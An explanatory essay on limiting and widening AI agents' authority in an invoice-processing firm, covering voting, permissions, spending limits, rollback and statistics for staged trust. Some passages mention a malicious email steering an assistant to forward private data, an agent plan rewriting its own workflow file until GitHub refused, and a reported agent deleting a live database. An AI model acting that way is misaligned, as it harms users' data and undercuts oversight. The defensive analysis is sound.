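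Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. In two of the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues print for it, the model reads the list of disks on one peg from the wrong end and mistakes the bottom disk for the top one. These errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur on the same cases. Both wrong answers leave a larger disk on top of a smaller one, so a program that checked moves against the puzzle's rules would have rejected them without a vote.

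Voting can make a wrong answer unlikely but cannot rule it out, so *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) describes it as "stochastic redundancy", in contrast to deterministic methods. A fixed rule excludes every answer that breaks it and costs far less than another 15 votes.

### What the Six Sigma Agent paper measured

Patel and colleagues apply voting to office work, including invoices. Their system splits a job into small actions and gets five answers to each, preferably from different companies' models. Because two correct answers may be worded differently, the system groups answers with similar meanings. If the largest group contains at least 60% of the answers, a model picks the best one in it. Otherwise the system asks for four more answers at a time, up to a total of 13.

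The paper's main claim is a rate of 3.4 defects per million actions, the manufacturing standard known as Six Sigma. This figure appears in a table of experimental results, but according to the appendix, the defect rates follow directly from a formula for the probability that a majority of $n$ independent answers are wrong.

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Five answers reduce a 5% error rate to 0.11% | Calculated |
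| Thirteen answers reduce it to 3.4 per million | Calculated, although the formula actually gives about 1 per million |
| 14,700 times fewer errors than a single small model | Calculated, by dividing 50,000 per million by 3.4 |
| The system asked for extra votes on 8% of financial, 12% of customer support and 14% of contract actions | Reported as observed |
| Error correlation of 0.42 at first, 0.18 with more random variation in the answers, and 0.08 with different model families | Reported as observed |

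Patel and colleagues don't say how many cases the observed figures are based on. If the correlation figures are right, they undermine the headline claim. The paper gives an upper limit on the error rate when answers are correlated. With a 5% error rate per answer and a correlation of 0.08, that limit is about 4,000 defects per million, even with 13 answers. The true rate could be lower, but the limit is too high to guarantee anything close to 3.4 per million.

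The stopping rule can also let errors through. If three of the first five answers share the same error, they make up 60% of the votes, so the system accepts the error without asking for more. Elsewhere the paper says a 3–2 split does trigger extra votes. But even if the system required four matching answers out of five, under the same assumptions, about 30 errors per million would still get through.

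The paper's most useful evidence may be a single worked example. The system took eight actions to compare an invoice for $47,832.15 with a contract and find that the supplier had charged $234.18 too much for maintenance. One of five agents added up a column wrongly, and the system asked four more before settling on a total by eight votes to one. Voting produced the right total, but a spreadsheet would have added the column correctly the first time.

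### Which invoice steps qualify

The main objection to voting and splitting work into very small steps is that these methods suit tasks whose steps are known beforehand and whose answers can be compared, and much office work has neither property. Nobody can list in advance the steps needed to calm an angry customer, and two good replies may not share a sentence. The million-step experiment suited these methods unusually well because every agent received the winning strategy in its instructions and every move had one right answer. Cognizant describes the achievement as "flawless execution of a known plan".

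Meyerson and colleagues accept that finding a plan is a different problem from carrying one out, and suggest that agents vote on the plan as they do on each step. In a first trial, agents decided for themselves how to break up multiplication problems, then voted on both the breakdown and the results. They solved every problem with five-digit numbers and about 95% of those with six-digit numbers. This partly answers the objection about known steps, but multiplication still has one right answer.

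Patel and colleagues group answers by meaning to handle answers that don't match exactly. This helps when one model writes "$5M" and another writes "5 million". But "refund €50" and "refund €500" are also very similar as text, and software that grouped them together would count them as agreement.

A more modest reply is that many office jobs contain steps that do qualify, even if the whole job doesn't. Most of the ten invoice steps are of this kind:

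| Step | Suitable automatic check | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the document | Repeated readings with voting; lines must add up to the total | A smudge that misleads every reading |
| 2. Find the supplier | Tax number must match the record | A record that is itself wrong |
| 3. Check for duplicates | Compare supplier, invoice number and amount | The same bill under a new number |
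| 4. Match to an order | Order number and prices must agree | Purchases made without an order |
| 5. Compare with what arrived | Quantities must agree | Damaged goods recorded as fine |
| 6. Check tax and total | Recalculate the sums; vote on the tax category | A tax rule that all the models misunderstand |
| 7. Assign to an account | Account must be on a permitted list; vote on the choice | A permitted but unsuitable account |
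| 8. Schedule the payment | Date must meet the supplier's terms | Wrong terms in the supplier's record |
| 9. Pay | Amount and bank details must match the approved records | Bank details that someone changed earlier |
| 10. Post to the ledger | Entry must balance and equal the payment | A balanced entry in the wrong account |

Fixed rules can do most of the checking at steps 2 to 5 and 8 to 10. Ordinary software could also do much of the work in those steps, leaving the agent to read documents and deal with exceptions. Voting is most useful at steps 1 and 6, where a model has to interpret something but there is still a right answer. Step 7 is harder because whether a new roof counts as a repair or an investment can be a matter of judgement, and five models may agree only because they have the same bias.

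Voting needs particular care at step 9, because five agents that each attempt the payment could pay the supplier five times. Patel and colleagues therefore treat actions that use outside tools separately from pure reasoning, and design them so that repeating an action has no further effect. The invoice firm could have its agents vote on a proposed payment, then have ordinary software send it once.

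## The case for limiting authority and keeping actions reversible

Reviewers and automatic checks both miss some errors, and nobody can say exactly how many. Supporters of limited authority therefore assume that the agent will sometimes go wrong, and ask how much damage it can do before somebody notices. If the invoice firm's bank lets the agent pay out at most €5,000 a day, the agent cannot lose more than that in a day. The limit holds whether the agent misreads a scan, misunderstands a rule or accepts a forged invoice, and the firm doesn't need to know how often the agent makes mistakes.

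The idea of limiting authority is much older than AI. Security engineers give each program only the access it needs, a principle called least privilege, and accountants divide the handling of money among several people.

OWASP, an open community of software-security specialists, applies the principle to language models in *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, an entry in its list of risks. The entry defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets a system take damaging actions when the model's output is unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated, whatever the cause. OWASP (2026) has since moved this risk from sixth to third place, after testing expert opinion against thousands of real incidents. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, recommends "assuming AI will sometimes fail or be fooled" and putting enforceable controls around it. The incidents were security incidents, though, so the ranking is better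 evidence about attacks than about ordinary errors, such as an agent misreading a number.

### Permissions outside the model

OWASP traces excessive agency to three causes: tools that do more than the job requires, permissions that are too broad, and freedom to take high-impact actions without confirmation. In its main example, an assistant summarises a person's email. It only needs to read messages, but the developer has chosen a plug-in that can also send them, so a malicious email could trick the assistant into forwarding private information. The developer could prevent this by choosing a plug-in that can only read messages, granting read-only access to the mail service, or requiring the user to press "send" on every message.

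OWASP recommends that the connected system, rather than the model, check every request against the organisation's security policy. The invoice firm's supplier database would let the agent's login read bank details but not change them. The March mix-up of two suppliers would then never reach the stored records, and the April payment would go to the right account. If the firm only told the agent never to change bank details, the model that makes the mistakes would also have to enforce the rule.

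A refusal also makes a silent error visible, provided the job stops. An agent may overlook the refusal, as one did in Wang and colleagues' collection, so the software around it should halt the job and alert somebody.

Permissions that were sensible at launch can become too broad later. Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC), CISA and four other agencies describe a scenario in their joint guidance of May 2026. A company gives a purchasing agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once. An attacker who takes over a minor tool connected to the agent can then approve payments, and the logs look normal because the payments carry the agent's trusted identity. The agencies recommend limiting permissions to what the task needs and verifying them at every request.

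*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) names three ways an agent can exceed its authority: it can use a permission nobody granted, overspend its budget or keep acting after its time has run out. A grant of authority should therefore specify the permitted actions, a budget and an end date. For example, the invoice agent's access to the payment queue could expire every evening.

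Separating test data from live data is another form of least privilege. The firm can try a new tax rule on a copy of last month's invoices, in a system with no connection to the bank or the ledger. If the rule wrongly treats foreign invoices as tax-free, the firm finds 200 wrong results in a test report instead of in its accounts. The test agent needs its own login with no access to live data, because an agent that can reach both may confuse them. (In 2025 an agent on the coding platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database.)

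### Separation of duties

In a well-run accounts department, the person who proposes a payment cannot also change the supplier's bank details or release the money, so one person's mistake or fraud is not enough to send money to the wrong place. COSO, which publishes a widely used framework for internal control, extended such controls to AI in *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026). According to Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI*, firms should match the amount of review, approval and separation of duties to the risk of each use and to how far the AI's output drives decisions or automated processes.

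ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest dividing agents into roles such as "Reader" and "Actuator", each with clear boundaries. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges, and from passing authority to other agents without a record and an expiry time. At the invoice firm, the division might look like this:

| Role | Can do | Cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Reading agent | Extract data from invoices | Propose payments |
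| Proposing agent | Match invoices to orders and propose payments | Change bank details or release money |
| Clerk | Change bank details after calling the supplier | Release money |
| Payment software | Release payments that match the approved records | Alter an amount or an account |
| Finance manager | Raise limits and stop the agents | Change bank details |

This division stops an error from spreading only if the second party has its own source of information. The payment software will catch a wrong account number if it looks up the number in the approved record, but not if it takes the number from the agent's proposal. The clerk's call works for the same reason, as long as the clerk uses a phone number already on file and not one from the new invoice. Two agents built on the same model give weaker protection, because they may make the same mistake.

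### Limits, delays and stop controls

Suppose the clerk makes a mistake and a wrong bank account gets into the records anyway. The supplier is a courier company that has sent the firm 200 invoices of €500 each, or €100,000 in total. The agent submits payments at 9:00 every morning, starting on Monday, and the firm cannot recover money once it has left. These figures are illustrative.

With no limit, the agent submits all 200 payments on Monday and the firm loses €100,000. With a total limit of €5,000 a day, the agent can make ten of these payments on Monday and ten on Tuesday. If the firm finds the error just before Wednesday's payments, it has lost at most €10,000. If every payment instead waits 48 hours before release, the firm loses nothing, but it has found the error only an hour before Monday's payments were due to go out.

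| Control | Error found Wednesday 8:00 | Wednesday 10:00 | Friday 8:00 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | €100,000 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| €5,000 daily limit | €10,000 | €15,000 | €20,000 |
| 48-hour delay | €0 | €100,000 | €100,000 |
| Both | €0 | €5,000 | €10,000 |

The delay protects everything or nothing, depending on whether the firm finds the error in time. The limit always allows some loss but keeps it from growing quickly. With both, a daily limit $L$, a delay of $D$ days and detection after $T$ days, the greatest possible loss is about

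$$L \times \max(0,\; T-D),$$

rounded up to a whole day's payments. Finding errors a day sooner is therefore worth as much as another day of delay.

A two-day delay keeps money from going to the wrong account only if a person or program uses the time to check the payment. The firm could automatically message a supplier's existing contact whenever the supplier's bank account changes, so that the supplier has two days to object. The delay causes little inconvenience when invoices are due in 30 days, because the agent can submit each payment two days earlier.

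A limit on each action stops single large errors. A €5,000 limit on each payment would block the €1,450 invoice that the agent misread as €14,500, but it would let through all 200 payments to the courier. To stop small errors that add up through repetition, the firm needs a limit on the total.

Some harmful actions involve no money, so firms also use rate limits, which cap the number of actions in a given period. OWASP says that rate limits and monitoring reduce damage by giving people more time to notice harmful actions, but don't prevent those actions. An agent with a faulty rule might change 1,000 supplier addresses in a minute. If the database accepted only 20 changes an hour, an employee who checked after two hours would find 40 wrong addresses.

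Once somebody notices an error, the firm needs a way to stop the agent. It should name the person who may do this, and a deputy for evenings and holidays, because otherwise employees may each wait for someone else to decide. Stopping the agent should mean withdrawing its login and freezing the payment queue, because a message telling it to stop would work only if the model followed it. The person who stops the agent also needs a list of unfinished jobs, since an abrupt stop could leave invoices marked as paid while the money is still in the queue.

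The joint guidance recommends automating part of this, with software that restricts an agent's permissions when the agent behaves unexpectedly, and default settings that make the agent stop and call a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain.

### Rollback and repair

Limits on authority reduce the number of mistakes a firm has to repair, but to repair the rest, it needs to know what its records contained before each mistake. A versioned record keeps every earlier value, with the date of each change and the login that made it. If the firm finds in May that a courier's account number has been wrong since March, it can restore the February value and list every payment made in between. The firm should version each supplier's record separately, because restoring the whole database to its February state would also undo every correct change made since.

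When something goes wrong in the middle of a job, the software also has to decide what to undo. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SHIELDA*, proposed a framework for this after reviewing 55 studies and identifying 36 types of failure in agents' work. It makes three decisions separately:

- how to handle the failed operation, for example by trying again, switching to another tool or asking a person;
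- whether to continue the job, skip the step or abort;
- how to repair what has already changed.

How to repair an error depends on what it changed. If it changed nothing, no repair is needed. If it changed the agent's internal state, such as its memory, a rollback restores an earlier clean version. If it had an effect outside the agent, compensation reverses that effect, for example by requesting a refund.

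When an error has spread from an early step to later ones, the framework aborts the job and rolls back. This would remove the misread €14,500 from the agent's memory, but it would not recover a payment the agent had already made. In that case the firm would need compensation as well. Of the framework's 48 ready-made combinations, only four include a rollback and six include compensation, while the other 38 include neither.

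Zhou and colleagues tested the framework on AutoPR, an agent that proposes changes to software on GitHub. They asked it to add a reviewer to a proposed change and note this in a file. The agent's plan included rewriting the file that controlled its own workflow, and GitHub rejected the change because the agent lacked permission. Retrying the same plan would have failed again, so the framework's procedure was to trace the rejected file back to the plan, add an instruction not to touch such files and have the agent make a new plan. The second attempt went through, and nothing needed repair because GitHub had blocked the first before it changed anything.

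This is weak evidence for the framework because it comes from a single case that Zhou and colleagues designed to fail, and they simulated part of the system by analysing logs by hand. The second attempt also created a text file requesting a review, which is not quite the same as adding a reviewer. The case is better evidence for limiting permissions. GitHub's refusal stopped a plan that the agent had not recognised as bad, and produced the error message that the recovery procedure started from. A payment to a wrong but valid account would have produced no error message, so the recovery procedure would not have started.

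Retrying a failed tool call, the framework's standard response, is risky with payments. If the connection drops after the agent sends a payment but before the bank confirms it, the agent cannot tell whether the money has left. If it tries again, the firm may pay twice, and if it gives up, the supplier may get nothing.

To prevent duplicate payments, each payment can be given a fixed identifier, such as the supplier's tax number plus the invoice number. The payment software records every identifier it has processed. If the same one arrives again, the software returns the original result and sends no money. Software must derive the identifier from the invoice, because if an agent made up a new one for each attempt, the payment software would not recognise the duplicate.

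### Small errors, lasting effects and lost work

Limits don't stop errors that stay within them. Suppose that 900 of the firm's monthly invoices are for less than €5,000 and average €500, and that the agent overpays each of them by 2%. The firm then loses an average of €10 per invoice, or €9,000 a month, though no single payment comes near the limit. Over a year it loses €108,000, more than it would have lost on the courier. Random sampling can easily miss a single disastrous payment, but it quickly finds an error that affects every small invoice, so each control catches errors that the other misses.

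A more serious objection is that some effects cannot be undone. If an agent emails one customer's details to another, the firm can send a correction, but the recipient has already read them. If the agent wrongly threatens a customer with legal action, the firm can refund the customer and still lose them. Supporters of reversibility reply that the firm can often hold such a message before it goes out, by keeping it as a draft or delaying it for an hour. This works for a monthly statement but not for a customer waiting in a live chat, where the firm has to restrict what the agent may promise or have a person answer.

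Whether actions can be reversed in practice also depends on how many there are. An employee can correct one wrong ledger entry in 15 minutes, but correcting 200 takes 50 hours, and by then some people will have acted on the wrong entries. This is another argument for limiting the total number of actions an AI can take.

Tight limits also reduce the benefit of having an agent. The 900 smaller invoices total €450,000 a month, or €22,500 per working day if there are 20 working days. With a total limit of €5,000 a day, the agent could pay only about 200 of them a month. A clerk would handle the other 700, which would cost €1,400 a month at €2 for each three-minute check. In the courier example, the limit reduces the loss from €100,000 to €10,000, so it is worth its cost if such an error would otherwise happen more often than about once every five years. A firm that has used agents for six months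 can hardly know how often such an error would happen.

ASD's ACSC and its partners accept the loss of efficiency. Until security practices and standards mature, they want organisations to prioritise reversibility and containing risk, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, this advice would probably stop the invoice agent from making payments. The firm could still have it read invoices, match them to orders and propose payments, with a clerk or ordinary software releasing the money.

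A total daily limit slows down payments to every supplier, even though only the courier's account had changed. The firm could instead limit only new or changed accounts, allowing one €500 payment to each and holding the rest until the supplier confirms that the money has arrived. In the courier example, the firm would lose €500 and pay all the other suppliers on time.

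## The case for widening authority in stages

When a firm lifts the €500 limit on a new bank account after the supplier confirms the account, it is already widening authority based on evidence. Supporters of staged trust would treat the agent the same way.

Supporters disagree about what counts as evidence. Some look at the system's record inside the firm. IDC's *Six Conditions Determine When AI Earns Autonomy in Any Business Function* (2026), an article from a market-research company, describes trust as an accumulated record rather than a technical threshold. A proposal filed by an individual in June 2026 with the IETF, an internet standards body, compares an agent to a new employee who earns authority by completing tasks reliably and asking for guidance at the right moments. According to the proposal, an agent with 200 successful sessions currently holds the same credentials as one that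 started this morning.

Others would widen authority because AI models in general have improved. If a firm wrote its approval rules for last year's model, its clerks may be reviewing work that no longer needs review.

The two arguments conflict when a better model is released. The argument from general progress supports giving the agent more authority at once, but the argument from the agent's own record does not, because the new model has no record yet.

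### A ladder for the invoice job

The invoice firm might widen the agent's authority in five stages. The conditions are illustrative, and "clean" means free of serious errors that the automatic checks missed, such as a wrong payee or amount. If the firm also counted every debatable choice of cost account as an error, it would probably never give the agent more authority.

| Stage | What the agent does | What people do | Condition for the next stage |
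|---|---|---|---|
| Observe | Processes copies of invoices in a test system | Process every invoice themselves and compare results | 100 clean invoices |
| Draft | Fills in the data and proposes a payment | Correct the draft and enter it | 300 clean invoices |
| Act with approval | Enters the invoice and submits the payment | Approve each payment before release | 3,000 clean invoices |
| Act with sampled review | Pays small invoices without approval | Check one in 20 afterwards | 300 clean reviews |
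| Act within limits | Pays small invoices up to a daily total | Handle exceptions and audit occasionally | None |

Holmström's article *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (City University of Hong Kong Press, 2026) describes three similar tiers. In the first, the agent only advises. In the second, it takes narrow actions when specified evidence is in place. In the third, it completes a defined class of routine jobs without prior approval. In his example, a second-tier agent that answers billing questions may tell a customer the status of an invoice if the ledger entry matches and nothing suggests hardship or fraud, but it may not waive a fee.

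Holmström treats every move up a tier as a new decision to grant authority, because AI ability is uneven. He cites an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which management consultants used GPT-4, an older OpenAI model. The model made them faster and better at some tasks but less often correct on another that looked similar. Success at one step of a workflow is therefore weak evidence that an agent will succeed at the next. One that reads invoices perfectly may still be bad at deciding whether a partial delivery justifies a partial payment.

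Holmström would have firms write each decision into a "delegation contract", an internal document that lists what the agent may do, what evidence it needs, when it must stop and ask, and who can suspend it. The manager of the workflow owns the document, and a senior manager approves the tier before the agent can change records or write to outsiders. The firm reopens the decision after an incident, a shift in how often staff override the agent, or any change to the model, the prompt (the agent's written instructions), the data sources, the connected software or company policy. He supplies a template but doesn't measure whether firms that follow this procedure have fewer errors.

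*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) likewise treats an agent's degree of autonomy as a design decision, separate from its capabilities. The invoice firm can keep a very capable agent at the drafting stage for as long as it likes.

Published designs tend to make promotion slower than demotion. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent holds a separate level for each skill. Moving up requires evidence and a recorded human decision, while the system moves a skill down automatically when quality drops. In an example from AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, an agent enters a tier only if its score stays at least five points above the tier's lower edge for a whole observation period. It drops out when its score falls to that edge, and the five-point gap keeps it from switching back and forth. In *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design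 for running computer networks, patterns of human overrides trigger review and possible demotion.

This asymmetry makes sense for payments. If the firm demotes a good agent by mistake, it loses some clerk hours, but if it promotes a bad one, it may lose money it can't recover. Demotion may be hard in practice, though, because by the time an agent has paid invoices alone for a year, the clerks who used to pay them may have other jobs. The practitioner's blog tianpan.co (2026) also warns that demotion damages trust, and advises firms to set strict conditions for promotion before the agent starts work.

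### How long a record has to be

Suppose that each job independently contains a serious error with probability $p$. The chance of $n$ clean jobs in a row is $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

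$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an agent completes 300 jobs without an error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 1%. An agent with a higher rate would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean jobs. If the agent makes an error, the firm needs a longer record to support the same claim.

| Errors in the record | Jobs needed to show a rate below 1% | Jobs needed to show a rate below 0.1% |
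|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 |
| 2 | 630 | 6,300 |

Some published conditions are too weak by this standard. tianpan.co suggests promoting an agent if, among other conditions, its error rate on actions that change records stays below 0.5% over at least 500 operations. An agent could make two errors in 500 operations and meet this condition, but its true error rate could be as high as about 1.3%. An agent with a true error rate of 1% would meet the condition about one time in eight. Even 500 operations without an error would only show that the true rate is below 0.6%.

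*Earned Autonomy*, a developers' demonstration project, lets an agent issue refunds with full autonomy once it has passed 95% of as few as 12 cases and a human has approved the promotion. With only 12 cases, the agent has to pass them all. An agent that gets one refund in ten wrong has a 28% chance of doing so. The human who approves the promotion sees a perfect score, but the agent's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 22%.

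A success rate therefore means little unless the firm also knows how many cases it covers. Schachter's blog post, also titled *Earned Autonomy*, compares an agent that has succeeded eight times without a failure with one that has a record of almost 100 cases. A common statistical method, which starts by assuming that every success rate is equally likely, can estimate a 90% success rate for both. But the chance that the true rate is below 80% is 13% for the agent with the short record and under 1% for the other.

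A strict test also holds back many good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5% meets the 1% standard but has only a 22% chance of completing 300 jobs without an error. To pass about three times out of four, an agent needs an error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit. The firm can permit an error or two if it tests for longer, as the table shows.

At €2 for a three-minute check, reviewing 300 jobs costs €600 and reviewing 3,000 costs €6,000. If a firm handles 1,000 invoices a month and a clerk checks them all, it takes three months to check 3,000. If the clerk checks only a sample of one in 20, or 50 a month, it takes five years. A firm should therefore collect most of its evidence before it relaxes approval.

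With sampling, it also takes longer to discover that an agent has become worse. Suppose that 5% of jobs now go wrong, and that a clerk who never misses an error reviews one job in 20 at random. The chance that a job is both faulty and in the sample is $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.0025$, or one in 400. On average, the clerk finds the first faulty job after about 400 jobs, when the agent has produced about 20 faulty ones. That takes about eight working days at the invoice firm, which may be tolerable. But if only one job in 1,000 goes wrong, the clerk finds the first faulty one after 20,000 jobs on average, or 20 months. Real reviewers overlook some errors, so both delays will be longer.

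### How people widen authority in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides data on how much freedom people give to agents. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied whole sessions in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. It also studied a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through its public API, which other companies' software uses to reach Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as editing a file or sending a message. Privacy rules prevented the researchers from inspecting the underlying data by hand, so Claude classified it.

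By default, Claude Code asks users to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic attributes both changes to experienced users watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, instead of approving every step.

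That explanation is plausible, but others also fit the data. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default settings push beginners towards approval. People who reach 750 sessions may also have trusted the agent more from the start, since those who distrusted it had less reason to continue. Counting interruptions also doesn't measure how many errors got through in uninterrupted turns.

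In the API sample, 73% of tool calls appeared to have a human involved in some way, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. The 73% is an upper bound, because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Involvement was also less common in complex work (67% of calls) than in the simplest tasks (87%). The 0.8% depends heavily on the kind of work. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls, and programmers can usually undo an edit to a file. At the invoice firm, one of the ten steps is a payment, so up to 10% of the agent's actions may be irreversible.

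Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, a gap it calls a "deployment overhang". It offers two main pieces of evidence. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns in Claude Code (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45, without the jumps one would expect if new models were the only cause of this steady growth. Among Anthropic's own staff, the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

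The first finding suggests that people can give a model more freedom without waiting for a better one. It doesn't show how much more would be safe, and the typical turn still lasted only about 45 seconds. The second is more relevant because it includes success, but Claude judged that success, and the users worked for Anthropic, which built Claude. Anthropic warns that its strongest findings may not apply outside programming, because programmers can test the output before they use it.

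Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the conclusion, because it earns more when customers give its agents more work. It uses the findings to argue against rules requiring people to approve every action. The invoice firm's figures support part of that argument, since approving all ten steps of every invoice would take 500 hours a month, but they do not support removing approval from payments.

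### What models can do at 50% and 80% reliability

Anthropic also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to support its claim of an overhang. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% success rate on tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The longest turns in Claude Code lasted about 42 minutes. Anthropic says the two figures are not directly comparable, because METR's measures how long a person would need and the Claude Code figure measures how long the model runs.

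METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the length of task an agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. At the 50% horizon, the agent fails half the time, which is too often for a firm to trust it with paying suppliers.

A model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, is much shorter at 80% than at 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%. For Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from 2026, *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus) gives a 50% horizon of about 16 hours, and *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam) gives an 80% horizon of 4 hours. Both horizons have become several times longer in a year, but a model that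 processes 1,000 invoices a month with an 80% success rate would still fail on 200 of them.

Marcus points out that there are no METR data at 95% or 99% reliability, the levels that matter to a business. The odds of success are 1 to 1 on tasks that take a person 16 hours and 4 to 1 on tasks that take 4 hours, so each halving of the task length doubles the odds. As a rough extrapolation, if this continued, 99% reliability, or odds of 99 to 1, would require tasks that take a person less than ten minutes, and 99.9% would require tasks of about one minute.

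Even these figures may be too generous. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally difficult for AI. Within that range, a shorter task may not be much safer to delegate.

The estimates are also imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at 12 hours, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, partly because the model had solved some of the hardest test tasks. He adds that the test tasks are self-contained and easy to verify, while office work often depends on other people and has unclear goals.

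Naam compares the benchmark with what AI companies report about their own work. He finds that agents reach 80% success on internal tasks that take about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is less certain than it looks because it includes his own adjustment for ambiguous or unsolvable tasks. The tasks also come from AI research, which is demanding and probably harder than paying a courier's invoice.

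AI agents are nevertheless improving in general. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents at OpenAI completed 46% of research tasks of that length without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. But the success rate was 79% for monitoring model training and only 25% for writing the software that runs models for users. Some work that appeared complete contained mistakes that took people substantial effort to correct.

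METR's November 2026 update found a similar unevenness. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models kept improving at tasks with checkable answers but remained weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the model-designed evaluations useful. The invoice firm might therefore expect a new model to read scans better, but it has less reason to expect better decisions about whether a new roof is a repair or an investment.

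*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats reliability as separate from capability and argues that agents with more autonomy should be required to be more reliable. On that view, a better model is a good reason to start a new trial, which costs little at the observing stage, but it does not justify skipping the trial.

### Easy cases, rare errors and updates

A firm's own record can also mislead it, because people tend to give an agent easy work first. OpenAI warned that part of its improvement may reflect which tasks its researchers chose to delegate, as Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026) reports.

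Suppose the invoice firm's agent makes a serious error in 0.1% of ordinary invoices and 5% of difficult ones, such as those for partial deliveries. While clerks handle the difficult ones, the agent has a 74% chance of processing 300 invoices in a row without a serious error. If the firm then gives it all 1,000 invoices, of which 100 are difficult, the agent will make about six serious errors a month instead of one. A record of short jobs may likewise be a poor guide to long ones.

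Supporters reply that the firm should keep separate records for different kinds of work, as *The Digital Apprentice* does for skills. tianpan.co suggests letting an agent issue refunds of up to $50 first, then $100, then $200, with a new record at each level. Separate records solve much of the problem, but each contains fewer cases. With only 100 difficult invoices a month, the firm needs three months to collect 300 and two and a half years to collect 3,000. For some kinds of work, it will never have enough cases and will have to keep human approval.

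The $3/n$ rule also assumes that the jobs are independent. If the agent's success depends entirely on the layout of the invoice, 300 invoices from ten suppliers amount to ten tests, and the upper bound is 26% instead of 1%. The agent could make errors on every invoice from an eleventh supplier with an unusual layout.

Rare errors are harder to deal with. An agent that sends one payment in 1,000 to the wrong company will complete 300 jobs without such an error 74% of the time, and a single one could cost more than the firm has saved. Supporters of staged trust can answer that a record measures common errors, while spending limits and fixed rules have to contain the rare ones. The firm can also create rare situations deliberately, for example by inventing 300 invoices from suppliers with nearly identical names. This produces evidence in a day that might take years to collect from real invoices,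 but only about errors that somebody has thought of.

Such tests have limits. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) holds that evidence from a test system applies only to that system, and that skill at analysis is not evidence of skill at acting alone. An agent could propose 3,000 correct payments at the drafting stage and then pay a supplier twice when the connection to the bank drops, because drafting never tested that situation.

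Model updates are the most awkward problem for a firm that relies on its own record, because that record comes from the previous model. Under the same proposal, evidence that has expired or no longer applies cannot support a promotion. Applied strictly, this rule would send the agent back to the start after each update. Rebuilding a record of 3,000 approved payments takes three months, so if the vendor changed the model every two months, the agent would never reach sampled review.

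A firm can shorten this by running the new model on old invoices whose correct results it already knows. *Soei* (2026), a design for agents that write software, uses repeated tests of this kind and automatically demotes an agent if, for example, a model upgrade makes its results worse. Ordinary software could check the model's results on 3,000 old invoices far faster than a clerk could. But the old invoices won't include next year's tax rules or a new supplier's layout, and they don't test the live connection to the bank.

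After an update, the invoice firm could therefore test the agent on the old invoices first, then have a clerk approve the next 300 live payments, which takes about six working days. If neither test finds errors, the agent could return to sampled review with a lower daily limit, which the firm would raise as the new record grows.

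## Do errors multiply from step to step?

At 99% accuracy per step, the product formula predicts about 96 faulty invoices out of 1,000. Anyone who uses that figure to decide how long an agent may work unchecked assumes that errors are independent, accuracy stays constant and no later step repairs a mistake. In experiments with AI models, none of these assumptions fully holds. Errors accumulate over long jobs, but a few large failures can cause most of the damage, and the damage can build up more slowly or more quickly than the formula predicts.

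### Twenty edits to the same document

Measuring how much damage a model does to a document over many edits is hard, because somebody would have to work out what the document should look like after each one. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) avoids this problem by having models undo every edit. In one example, a model splits a non-profit organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges them back into one file in date order, which should match the original.

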